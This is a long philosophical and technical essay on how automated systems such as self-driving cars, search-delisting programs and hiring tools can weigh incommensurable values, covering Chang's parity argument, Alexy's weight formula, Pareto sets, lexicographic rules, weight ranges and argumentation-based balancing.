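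Valences only need to be ranked, so nobody has to decide how much more one person counts than another. But the vehicle's choice then depends heavily on the thresholds. Near 7.78 metres per second, a tiny difference in the estimated impact with the wall can redirect the altruistic vehicle from the wall to a child. Adding up everyone's expected harm, including that of the people in the oncoming car, would favour the wall at both speeds.

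### Lives that may not be offset

In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules that restrict what a vehicle may weigh. As Geisslinger summarises them, designers should prevent dilemmas, protect people before animals and property, and never offset lives against each other or sacrifice bystanders. Evans and colleagues quote the commission's prohibition of "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Their own example ranks people by age, and they acknowledge that such rules might permit only broad categories such as cyclists and pedestrians. European Union legislation of August 2022 is a further obstacle to threshold egoism, because it forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside.

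The commission derives its ban on offsetting lives from human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution protects. Sacrificing an innocent person to save others would treat that person as a mere instrument. Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld also hold, in their book *Digital Humanism*, that lives may not be offset. On this view, looking for a better value of $b/a$ would be pointless, because no weight could make such an exchange permissible.

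Engineers can reply that a vehicle can't avoid distributing risk. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the IEAI, the Munich AI ethics institute that took part in the project, points out that even everyday decisions about braking and distance implicitly determine who faces more danger. A car that stays in the middle of its lane because nobody thought about the cyclist still exposes the cyclist to some risk. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the vehicle shouldn't weigh risks at all, but it doesn't show that every way of weighing them is permissible.

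The commission itself wants vehicles to minimise harm. Geisslinger reconciles this with the ban by arguing that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so programming a vehicle to minimise casualties is defensible, at least if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent. He believes that his algorithm meets this condition, but his results suggest that the reductions are unequal. Compared with a planner that ignores risk, the algorithm reduces harm to the vehicle's passengers by 23% and harm to vulnerable road users by 81%. Every group still benefits, which is a strong argument for the algorithm.

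The appeal to uncertainty also fails when the outcomes are certain. Suppose one path is certain to kill three people and the other is certain to kill a fourth, and none of the four is responsible. The average risk is 0.75 on the first path and 0.25 on the second. The greatest harm is the same on both paths, and so is inequality, because three of the six possible pairs of people have unequal risks in each case. Any positive weight on average risk therefore makes the vehicle kill one person to save three, which the ban forbids. The limit on acceptable risk doesn't help, because both paths exceed it and the program goes back to comparing them by the formula. A designer who accepts the ban would need a separate rule for such cases.

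### Which attributes people consider relevant

To use any of these methods, someone must first decide what should count. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles*, tested a way to find out. They started with a list of attributes drawn mostly from medical ethics and showed traffic scenarios to 100 people, all under 35 and recruited on campus. The participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5 and explained their answers. They could also add attributes of their own, which the better-known Moral Machine survey did not allow.

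| Attribute | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Everyone's claim to a normal span of life | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Preserving the vehicle | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

About half of the participants thought the list was complete. Gros and colleagues used the others' suggestions to add energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes damage to property and animals. They leave legislators to decide which attributes a vehicle should use. That seems wise, since participants considered a normal span of life somewhat relevant, which favours the young and so conflicts with the German ban on distinctions by age.

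The ratings are not weights, because they are ordinal, like Alexy's grades, and an attribute can be highly relevant even if only a large amount of it should change the decision. In ordinary driving, participants rated preserving the vehicle almost as relevant as physical harm. The Munich harm model leaves property out, so a developer who wanted to follow these answers would have to decide how much vehicle damage is as bad as a given injury.

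## Whether values of different kinds fit on one scale

A developer who asks how much vehicle damage is as bad as a given injury assumes that some amount of damage is equally bad. The formulas with numerical scores all depend on a similar assumption, because they turn each side of a conflict into a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Petersen objected that a ranking of values doesn't supply the ratios that the weight formula needs. A more radical objection is that sometimes the values can't even be ranked.

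### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, imagines someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is how good each tastes to that person at that moment. They try both and find neither better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but they still don't find it better than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet can't have been equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good desserts is also better than the other.

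In general form, with A+ as a slightly improved version of A, the argument runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. By step 3 it isn't, so A and B are not equally good.
5. A is therefore neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Every step of the argument must compare the options in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Adding a cash bonus to one of two careers does not show which career is more intellectually satisfying. Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to argue that some options are incomparable.

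No scalar score can reproduce this pattern. If $s$ is the score, step 2 requires $s(A^+) > s(A)$. If $s(A) = s(B)$, then $s(A^+) > s(B)$, which contradicts step 3. If $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ differ, the score ranks one option above the other, which contradicts step 1. Replacing 1, 2 and 4 with other values doesn't help, because the proof uses only the order of the numbers.

In the delisting case, suppose a reviewer thinks keeping the link to the old conviction is neither better nor worse than removing it. The search engine could also keep the link and show the report's date beside it, so that nobody takes the conviction for a recent one. This is slightly better for the requester than the undated link and no worse for the public. The reviewer may still not think the dated link is better than removal. But a program that scores keeping and removing at 7 each, and the dated link at 8, must rank the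 dated link above removal.

Knoks and colleagues found this sensitivity in the additive rule. If the small-improvement argument is right, the sensitivity is a defect, at least for some conflicts.

Alexy's coarse grades partly avoid the problem. The interference with privacy is probably still moderate when the link has a date, so the quotient doesn't change and the tie remains. But a slightly larger improvement might turn a moderate interference into a light one, which would change the verdict at once.

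### Ignorance, incomparability or parity

One option may be better even if the reviewer doesn't know which. Step 1 is then false, a correct score may exist, and the developers only have to find it. Dworkin thought something like this about legal disputes. According to Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), Dworkin pictured a judge's confidence as a line from one side's claim to the other's, with a single point in the middle for a tie. A case will hardly ever fall exactly on that point, so on this view one side nearly always has the better argument.

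Chang replies with cases in which people have authority over the answer. Someone who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches may know how each feels and still find neither less painful overall. This reply is less convincing for the delisting request, because the reviewer doesn't know whether an employer will ever search for the name. But if ignorance were the whole problem, telling the reviewer everything about the employers would remove the difficulty. Boot points out that hard comparisons stay hard in thought experiments with only two variables, both known.

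Raz's explanation is that no comparison holds. He still thinks people can choose rationally between incomparable options. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can justify taking it, although the want was not one of the reasons compared. Chang objects that if the want mattered from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, using it changes the question. The same objection applies to a developer who breaks ties in favour of whatever costs the company less. Either the program should have weighed the cost from the start, or it is no longer comparing privacy with access. On Raz's view, an accurate formula would return no result for some pairs of options.

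Chang's own explanation is parity, which she defended in *The possibility of parity* (2002) as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Hard Choices* she explains parity using the size and direction of the difference between two options. When one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. The sorbet and the pie please in very different ways, yet are similar in overall value. A formula that subtracts one score from another can't represent this, because a nonzero difference is always positive or negative.

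*Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) recounts Chang's argument that the creativity of a sculptor, Michelangelo, can be compared with that of a composer, Mozart. Chang imagines a terrible composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then improves Talentlessi in small steps until he is as good as Mozart. She holds that no small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too.

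The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing all of them does. Elson argues in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that "comparable with" is vague in the same way, so the small steps don't prove that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable. That seems a serious problem for the argument, though it doesn't show that the two are incomparable.

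### Vagueness and several sets of weights

The philosopher John Broome attributes the hard cases to vagueness. He compares Stonehenge with a series of churches, ordered from the least to the most impressive. The first churches are clearly less impressive than Stonehenge and the last ones clearly more so. For some churches in between, it is indeterminate which is more impressive, much as it is indeterminate exactly when a man losing his hair becomes bald.

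Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness. She objects that people can settle a vague word by stipulation. If a club decides that "tall" begins at 180 centimetres, a member of 181 centimetres is tall and no question remains. But a graduate who stipulated that a legal career counts as better than a philosophical one would still wonder how the two really compare. Defenders of vagueness could reply that people also resist arbitrary lines between childhood and adulthood, because so much depends on them.

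Of these explanations for the absence of a ranking, vagueness requires the smallest change to a formula. A program can keep its arithmetic but use several permissible sets of weights, and call an option better only if it wins under all of them. The following scores for the delisting request are invented:

| Option | Privacy | Access | Total with equal weights | Total if privacy counts double | Total if access counts double |
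|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the link | 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Keep the link | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Keep the link and show the date | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 |

With equal weights, the dated link beats removal, as it must under any single score. With each of the other two sets of weights, the dated link beats the undated one, but removal beats each link under only one set. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The developers still have to decide which weights are permissible, and letting privacy or access count triple would leave more pairs without a winner.

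### Ranges instead of single scores

A related repair gives each option a range of numbers. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, examines a proposal by the philosopher Joshua Gert, under which one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose keeping the undated link ranges from 2 to 6 and removing it ranges from 3 to 5. The ranges overlap, so neither option is better. A dated link is better than the undated one only if its range starts above 6, which also puts it above the range for removal. Any improvement on keeping the undated link would therefore also be better than removing it.

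Chang proves that, on certain assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high as the other's and at least one is higher. If the dated link ranges from 2.5 to 6.5, the rule correctly ranks it above the undated link but not above removal.

She thinks this rule also fails when there are three options. Suppose apple juice ranges from 1 to 9, orange juice from 2 to 8 and pineapple juice from 3 to 7. Under the rule, none is better than another. A mixture that is better than both apple and pineapple must have a range that starts at 3 or higher and ends at 9 or higher, so it is also better than orange. But a mixture of apple and pineapple could surely be better than either ingredient without being better than orange juice.

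The difficulty arises because each option has only two numbers, as it also does under the two sets of unequal weights in the table. Three numbers are enough for the juices. Apple could score (1, 0, 0), orange (0, 1, 0) and pineapple (0, 0, 1), with one option counting as better than another if it is at least as high on all three scores and higher on at least one. The apple-pineapple mixture, at (1, 0, 1), is then better than either of its ingredients but not better than orange. Chang's result is therefore a good reason not to rely on ranges, but it doesn't rule out longer lists of scores.

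### Boot's case against rough equality

The simplest way to keep a single scale is to allow a margin of error. The philosopher James Griffin argued that if slightly improving one of two options doesn't make it better than the other, this shows only that the two were not precisely equal. They could still be roughly equal, and a program could treat scores within, say, 10% of each other as a tie.

Boot thinks this underestimates the problem. In his example, a health service can treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Treating the 500 sickest would give each one additional year of healthy life, or 500 years in total. Treating the other 500 would give each two additional years, or 1,000 in total. Suppose neither policy is better, and then a more effective drug raises the second total to 2,000 years. If the policies had been roughly equal, doubling the benefit of one should have made it clearly better. Boot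 finds it plausible that it still isn't, because the first policy helps the people in greatest need.

Someone who thinks four healthy years for one patient clearly outweigh one year for a sicker patient will reject the example, and Boot grants that none of his arguments is conclusive by itself. He also cites a study by Erik Nord, who asked people, including medical professionals, how much total benefit they would give up to help the worst-off. Their answers implied weights that differed by a factor of 70.

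If a program accepted every weight within a seventyfold range centred on equal importance for the two principles, 51 of the 81 ways to combine Alexy's nine grades would have no winner, compared with nine if the two principles had equal weight. With three grades, no combination would have a winner.

But Nord measured disagreement between people, and each person may have had a definite weight in mind. Boot admits such disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer. The range also depends on the most extreme answers, so a few unusual respondents could account for much of the factor of 70.

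Boot considers two options hard to compare only if neither value is definitely more important and the options differ significantly on both. A society with basic liberties and sufficient wealth ranks above a richer one without those liberties, even though liberty and wealth share no unit. Likewise, keeping a report of a minister's recent fraud available is better than sparing the minister slight embarrassment. A formula can get such cases right even if there is no exact exchange rate between privacy and access.

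### Importance for the constitution

The legal objection is that a court can't balance two interferences with rights that have nothing in common. Alexy cites the American legal scholar T. Alexander Aleinikoff for this objection and applies it to the *Titanic* case, where an insult to a disabled officer and an order to pay 12,000 Deutschmarks seem to have less in common than apples and oranges.

Alexy replies that the court compares the values' importance for the constitution, not the values themselves. He thinks this needs only a shared point of view and a scale of some kind, such as his three grades. He defends the shared point of view by pointing out that when lawyers disagree about what the constitution requires, each claims that the other is mistaken. Without a shared point of view, each could say only that something was valid from their own, so neither could be wrong, and rational discussion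 about constitutional values would be impossible.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't show that a common measure exists. Importance for the constitution is a covering consideration, like the taste of the desserts, and the small-improvement argument already depends on having one. Suppose two judges agree that awarding damages to the officer is neither better nor worse for the constitution than awarding nothing. Adding a paragraph to the award that reassures satirists about future jokes would make it slightly less of a threat to free speech without leaving the officer worse off. The judges may decide entirely by importance for the constitution and still not find the improved award better than no award.

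The scale doesn't supply a common measure either. Calling both the insult and the award serious gives them the same label, as a school can give one pupil a B for mathematics and another a B for painting. Someone would still have to show that the shared label stands for equal importance. Even the simplest version of the formula depends on the assumption that a serious interference with free speech is worse than a moderate interference with a person's dignity.

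Alexy's reply works for clear cases such as the tobacco warnings, where the reasons for requiring the warnings are plainly stronger. In close cases, a court must rule whether or not a common measure exists, so it may have to act as if one side weighed at least as much as the other. But having to rule isn't evidence that a common measure exists. Boot adds that the winning claim is then only partly justified, because neither claim outweighed the other.

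Alexy can accept much of this, because a stalemate in his theory doesn't require the two sides to be exactly equal. It is a bigger problem for the versions of the formula that add and multiply, and for any program that uses them.

An automated decision may not even fall under a shared constitution. European law provides a shared point of view for the delisting program, and courts to settle disputes about it. A company that sells a delivery robot in forty countries has no such law covering all of them. It could write its own document listing the relevant values and how to grade them, and its engineers could argue about the grades much as lawyers do. But the pedestrians who encounter the robot never accepted that document, and no court would hear their arguments about what it means. They may also weigh the values differently from one country to the next. Alexy's argument relies on people who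 already recognise the same constitution, so a company can't get the same result by writing one.

### Goodman's limits for artificial intelligence

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues from parity that AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices. Developers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which scores its overall performance with a single number. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this idea to goals in general, which he thinks are well understood as maximising a total of numerical rewards. But if two options are on a par, no pair of numbers represents how they compare, so Goodman concludes that the hypothesis fails for hard choices.

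The argument holds against a program that gives each option one score and picks the highest. It doesn't cover machine learning in general, because the number that training optimizes need not be the value of an option. Developers could train a program on many pairs of options that reviewers have labelled "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par", with the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. The number of mistakes is a scalar, but the program can still label two options "on a par".

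Laitinen and Sahlgren think such training would be difficult. Parity is not transitive, so two items can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. Mozart may be on a par with both Michelangelo and a slightly improved Michelangelo, even though the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that the training data would have to describe pairs of items, because parity can't be worked out from descriptions of single items, just as nobody can work out who loves whom from a list of people's qualities. A recruiter with 1,000 applicants needs 1,000 scores for an ordinary ranking, but those applicants form 499,500 pairs.

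They may be too pessimistic, because a relation between pairs can still follow from facts about each item. In the table for the delisting request, each option has its own two scores. Once someone has chosen the sets of weights, the program can use these scores to work out, without anyone labelling the pairs, that removal is unranked against both versions of keeping the link and that the dated version is better than the undated one.

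Goodman's main example of a hard choice is how to define fairness for a program that recommends job applicants. He cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible conditions generally conflict. The first is that a score must mean the same for women and men, so that 60% of the women and 60% of the men with a score of 0.6 are good candidates. The second is that good female and good male candidates must have the same average score, and the third is that the same must hold for women and men who aren't good candidates. Suppose 60% of the women who apply and 40% of the men are good candidates, and the program can distinguish applicants only by sex. It can satisfy the first condition by giving every woman 0.6 and every man 0.4. But then good female candidates average 0.6 and good male candidates 0.4, which violates the second condition.

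Goodman infers that some definitions of fairness are on a par. The proof doesn't show this, since two requirements can conflict even when one is more important. His claim that people should choose the definition is more convincing and doesn't depend on parity. Even if one definition were slightly better, applicants would have good reason to want someone who can answer for the choice.

### What choices reveal

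An economist might reply that people trade values against each other every day, whether or not they can state the rate. Reviewers who keep some links and remove others reveal the weights they give to different values. Geisslinger inferred weights in this way from choices in a survey about automated driving, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines in general should learn what people value by observing their choices.

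Goodman objects that a choice between options on a par doesn't reveal which is better. If Alice takes the pie over the sorbet, an observer who assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other will infer that she finds the pie at least as good. The observer will then predict that she would also take pie with cream over sorbet, and may be wrong.

Researchers often allow for some randomness in people's choices. In a common model, which Goodman mentions, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its utility $u$:

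$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}$$

Suppose reviewers split evenly between keeping and removing an undated link, and 95% of them prefer the same link with a date. The even split means that keeping and removing the undated link have the same utility, so the model predicts that 95% will also prefer keeping the dated link to removing it. If the reviewers still split about evenly on that choice, no assignment of utilities fits all three results. Developers can run this check before they trust weights learned from such choices.

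A failed check wouldn't prove parity, though. If half the reviewers strongly favoured privacy and half strongly favoured access, a date beside the link would also change few minds. Asking each reviewer about many similar requests would help to distinguish parity from disagreement between reviewers.

Knowing the revealed weights also does not settle whether anyone ought to use them. Goodman cites behavioural research in which people's preferences depend on whether they choose between two options or put a price on each, so a developer has to decide which answers to believe. Even consistent answers would show only how these people trade privacy against access, and a requester who is refused could still ask why the program should follow those people's preferences.

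### Who can commit

Chang thinks people can settle a choice between options on a par by committing to one. Someone who commits to a career in philosophy creates a new reason to pursue it, just as a promise creates a reason to keep it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't do this. A robot may end up doing one thing instead of another, but in their view it has no will or personal authority to make that outcome a reason.

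Laitinen and Sahlgren don't think a robot's designers can commit on its behalf either. If designers program the robot always to prefer P to R, it no longer recognises the choice between them as hard, and it may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. Designers may also lack the authority to commit for the robot, just as someone who isn't chairing a meeting lacks the authority to run it. Users can at most decide case by case, for instance when a delivery robot stops and phones them, but then the robot isn't fully autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider letting the robot flip a coin, which they think deserves a closer look.

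The point about authority is stronger than the point about deciding in advance. Legislatures routinely make decisions in advance for whole countries, for instance by fixing the number of years after which an employer may no longer ask about a conviction. Such a law will leave some hard cases, but it gives a program a better reason to favor privacy than a developer's own preference would, even if the developer chose the same number of years.

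### Incommensurability and AI safety

In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a post on AI safety about his 2025 article in *AI & Society*, McCay thinks incommensurable values may slow the automation of legal work, where decisions set justice against efficiency or rights against risk. A system that excelled at other tasks but couldn't resolve such conflicts rationally would, in his view, be only "super-ish", not superintelligent. It would also be harder to align with human values, because developers would have to align it with choices that can't be compared on one scale.

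The prediction about automation depends on a comparison with lawyers. If a conflict has no rational resolution, a human judge can't find one either, so a machine that fails to find one is no worse. McCay's point applies more strongly to alignment, because a system with a single score will rank some option as best in every conflict, and its developers and users may not notice that the score determined a choice their values left open.

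Incommensurability need not lead to paralysis, because a person may choose either of two options that are on a par, and in Boot's account trivial differences don't prevent a comparison. A reader commenting under the post had predicted paralysis, since almost any action might trade one incommensurable good for another. The same reader suggested that anyone unsure should act as if the values were commensurable, because only then do they have a reason to prefer one option. But assuming that privacy and access share a scale doesn't reveal their weights on it. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the true weights favour either side by the same amount is no closer to a decision.

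McCay wants developers to build models that recognise when they are comparing incommensurable values, and he suggests a kind of Turing test for this ability. His later post *an incommensurability benchmark* returns to the idea and mentions choosing which research problems matter as a task that may involve such values. Nobody knows the test's right answers, but the small-improvement argument offers a way to check whether a model's answers are consistent. An examiner could ask a model to compare keeping a link with removing it, the dated link with the undated one, and the dated link with removal. If the model rates keeping and removing the link as equally good, and the dated link as better than the undated one, it contradicts itself by denying that the dated link is better than removal.

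## Deciding when no option comes out best

A program's assessment may favor neither removing a link nor keeping it, but the person who sent the request still needs an answer. Developers can narrow the options down without ranking all of them. How many they can rule out depends on how much they are willing to specify about the values beforehand.

The invented scores for the delisting request are enough to compare the main methods:

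| Option | Privacy | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the link | 5 | 2 |
| Keep the link | 2 | 5 |
| Keep the link and show the date | 3 | 5 |

### The Pareto set

The least demanding method discards an option if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto set. Here the program discards the undated link because the dated one is equally good for access and better for privacy. The method needs only a ranking of the options on each value, so privacy and access can have separate scales. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes keeping a Pareto set as the standard technical response to incommensurable values.

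Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of liver allocation. When hospitals share donated livers over longer distances, sicker patients get them, but transport takes longer. Researchers simulated hundreds of American allocation policies and compared them by total deaths, regional differences in access and other outcomes. They could show which policies were worse than another in some way and better in none, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

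A delisting program still has to choose between removal and the dated link, because the method discards neither. The method also discards fewer options as the number of values grows. If the values ranked options independently of each other, one option in a pair would beat the other on every value half the time with two values, but only once in 512 with ten. The method also keeps options that make poor trade-offs. An option with 5.1 for privacy and 0 for access would stay in the set because no other option scores as high on privacy.

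*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes how a closer look at the available actions can reveal one that is best under any admissible weights. For example, a link that scored 5 on both values would beat all three options, and nobody would have to decide how much privacy matters. But the search may instead turn up an option such as showing the link only to people who type in both the name and the offence. If that scores 5 for privacy and 3 for access, it replaces removal but doesn't beat the dated link.

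### Strict priority as an infinite weight

If privacy has strict priority, the program picks the option with the most privacy and considers access only to break ties, so it removes the link. If access has priority, the two versions of keeping the link tie at 5, so the program picks the dated one, which has more privacy. The developers have to rank the values but don't have to say how much more one matters than another.

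The drawback is that the smallest advantage on the higher-ranked value outweighs any loss on the lower one. With privacy first, the option that scores 5.1 and 0 would beat removal. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, describe letting one dominant value decide as simple but "winner-takes-all". If the scores are so fine that exact ties never occur, access never affects the decision.

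Treating small differences as ties can make a program rank options in a circle. Suppose it compares options on privacy first, counts differences below 1 as ties, and breaks ties on access. If options A, B and C score 5, 4.2 and 3.4 on privacy and 1, 2 and 3 on access, then B beats A and C beats B on access, but A beats C on privacy.

Strict priority in effect gives the higher value infinite weight, so no amount of the lower value can outweigh even a small amount of the higher one. Mathematicians call such a scale non-Archimedean. On an Archimedean scale, such as weight in kilograms, enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one, so enough feathers outweigh a piano.

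Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, discuss both kinds of scale for a hospital robot that must either answer a patient's call or recharge its battery. The robot has only probabilities for what the patient needs, because patients might exaggerate the urgency if they could state it. Under one principle, the robot should answer urgent calls. Under a lower-ranked principle, it should recharge if the call is minor and the battery wouldn't last. The strength of each reason is the probability that its principle applies, multiplied by the principle's relevance, which is higher for higher-ranked principles.

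Suppose there is a 2% chance that the call is urgent and a 98% chance that it is minor. If answering an urgent call has a relevance of 100, the reason for answering has a strength of 2. If recharging has a relevance of 5 when the call is minor, the reason for recharging has a strength of 4.9, so the robot recharges. Raising the relevance of urgent calls to 250 would make the robot answer, but a slightly lower chance of an emergency would make it recharge again. Only an infinite relevance makes the robot answer however small the chance of an emergency.

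Baum and colleagues favour a finite relevance for this robot and accept that nobody can then guarantee that it will always attempt a rescue. For more dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, they think people will demand firmer guarantees. But a system with absolute principles may stop altogether, because two principles of the same rank can leave no permissible option.

To give some values strict priority over others, a program can keep a separate total for each rank and compare the highest rank first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses such "lexicographic" utilities. Separate totals work better than giving the top rank infinite weight. In standard computer arithmetic, 90% of infinity equals 1% of infinity, so a near-certain emergency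 in one room would tie with a remote possibility of one in another.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of rules, ranked by priority, that engineers have put into nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that one rule can rank above another, as avoiding collisions ranks above using the turn signals correctly, but two rules can also be equally important or incomparable.

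Incomparable rules are harder to handle. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that earlier researchers listed every complete ranking that fits the partial one. This becomes impractical as the number of rules grows, because ten mutually incomparable rules have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. The paper's method sorts the rules into priority classes instead. If the highest-priority class violated is the same for two paths, the method chooses the path with the smaller maximum violation in that class. It considers lower classes only if those violations are equal.

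### Ranges of weights

Between having no weights and having an infinite one, developers can state a range and choose an option only if it wins throughout. This extends the earlier idea of using several permissible sets of weights. Let $w$ be the weight of privacy and $1 - w$ the weight of access. Removal beats the dated link by

$$(5 - 3)w + (2 - 5)(1 - w) = 5w - 3$$

This is positive only if $w$ is above 0.6. If the developers accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.55, the dated link wins at every weight, so the program can choose it. A range from 1/3 to 2/3, which lets either value count up to twice as much as the other, leaves the program without a winner, as the separate sets of weights did.

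Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* to check verdicts on the quality of written answers. They prove that narrowing the range can add verdicts but never reverse one, so developers can start with a wide range and narrow it without contradicting earlier decisions. Whoever narrows the range should declare the narrower range as an extra assumption, because the original criteria didn't settle the case.

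The method needs more than rankings, because the size of the gap between 3 and 5 on privacy affects the sum. A small change in the range of weights can also change the result. The method selects the dated link if the range ends at 0.59 but gives no verdict if it ends at 0.61, though few people could explain why 0.61 is an acceptable weight and 0.62 is not.

Compromises cause another difficulty. Suppose the search engine can move the link to the second page of results, which scores 4 for privacy and 3 for access. Under each weight from 0.3 to 0.7, either removal or the dated link scores higher, but no single option beats the compromise under all of them. A program that discards an option only when a single rival beats it under every weight in that range will keep the compromise. A program that keeps only options that are best under some weight will drop it, even though people who want each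 side to get something may well prefer it.

Language models may not apply such a rule reliably. Pan and colleagues gave six models the results of comparing two answers on five yes-or-no criteria. The models had to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The instructions forbade weights and majority voting. All six models were right whenever one answer met this standard or the two were equal on every criterion. But in the 1,345 cases where each answer was better on some criterion, they wrongly named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two, and that answer was always the one ahead on more criteria, as under the forbidden majority rule.

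Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. However, when one of these models, GPT-6.1-sol, judged the answers' actual text without being told how to trade off the criteria, it named a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Where scores already exist, a few lines of code can compare them without this risk.

### Balancing through argumentation

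All these methods give each value a single kind of weight. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two, taken from the philosopher Chris Tucker. A reason's justifying weight is how strongly it helps make an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it helps make the alternative impermissible.

One of Tucker's cases shows why justifying weight and requiring weight can differ. A child is trapped in a burning building. Someone nearby can save the child and get severely burned, stand by and watch, or go to a café to keep a promise to a friend. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but no requiring weight, since it excuses people from attempting a rescue without forbidding it. Saving the child has a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of 100. If each consideration had only one weight, 500 would beat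 100 and the rescue would be wrong. When the two weights are separate, neither the rescue nor staying out of the fire rules out the other.

Yu and colleagues express this in formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments as points in a network and conflicts as attacks between them. Each option is an argument. Option A attacks option B if the total requiring weight for A against B exceeds the total justifying weight for B against A. An option is permissible if no other option attacks it. In Tucker's case, the promise has a requiring weight of 25 and standing by has no justifying weight against it, so going to the café attacks standing by. Saving the child and going to the café both remain permissible.

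The main illustration is a judge who must decide which parent gets custody of a child. The child has a closer bond with the father, but the mother lives in a better school district. One parent also asks for shared custody, and the parents' ability to cooperate counts in favor of it.

| Option | Compared with | Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Mother | Bond | 7 | 3 |
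| Mother | Father | School | 6 | 2 |
| Father | Shared custody | Bond | 5 | 3 |
| Mother | Shared custody | School | 5 | 2 |
| Shared custody | Father | Cooperation | 1 | 4 |
| Shared custody | Mother | Cooperation | 1 | 4 |

Giving custody to the father doesn't attack giving it to the mother, because 3 is less than 6, and the reverse attack fails because 2 is less than 7. Both options attack shared custody, whose justifying weight is only 1. Shared custody attacks neither, because 4 is less than 5. The judge may therefore give custody to either parent.

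To choose between them, the program compares the margin by which each is permissible. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

The test for permissibility handles small improvements well. If the mother's school district were slightly better, choosing either parent would still be permissible. The final step loses this advantage. Comparing 7 − 2 with 6 − 3 is the same as comparing 7 + 3 with 6 + 2, so the program in effect adds each parent's two weights and picks the parent with the larger sum. If the sums were equal, any improvement would decide the result, as it does with a single score.

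Yu and colleagues call their weights illustrative, and the outcome depends on them. If cooperation had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 1, shared custody would be permissible too. The method can also leave no permissible option when two options attack each other. Yu and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every reason justifies more than it requires and each option has the same reasons with the same weights in every comparison. Their example meets neither condition, since cooperation requires more than it justifies and the bond has a weight of 7 in the comparison with the mother but 5 in the comparison with shared custody.

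### Recognising a hard choice

Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (FAccT 2026) that AI agents built as optimisers can't identify hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal. An agent with several objectives usually combines them into one score or computes a Pareto set. A single score can't represent a hard choice, as the small-improvement argument shows.

The Pareto set fails for a different reason. If eating cake counts as an objective, the set would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, although nobody finds it hard to choose between them. The set also doesn't distinguish hard choices from indifference. One shopper may be equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges, while another can't compare the two bundles. Both bundles are in the Pareto set for both shoppers.

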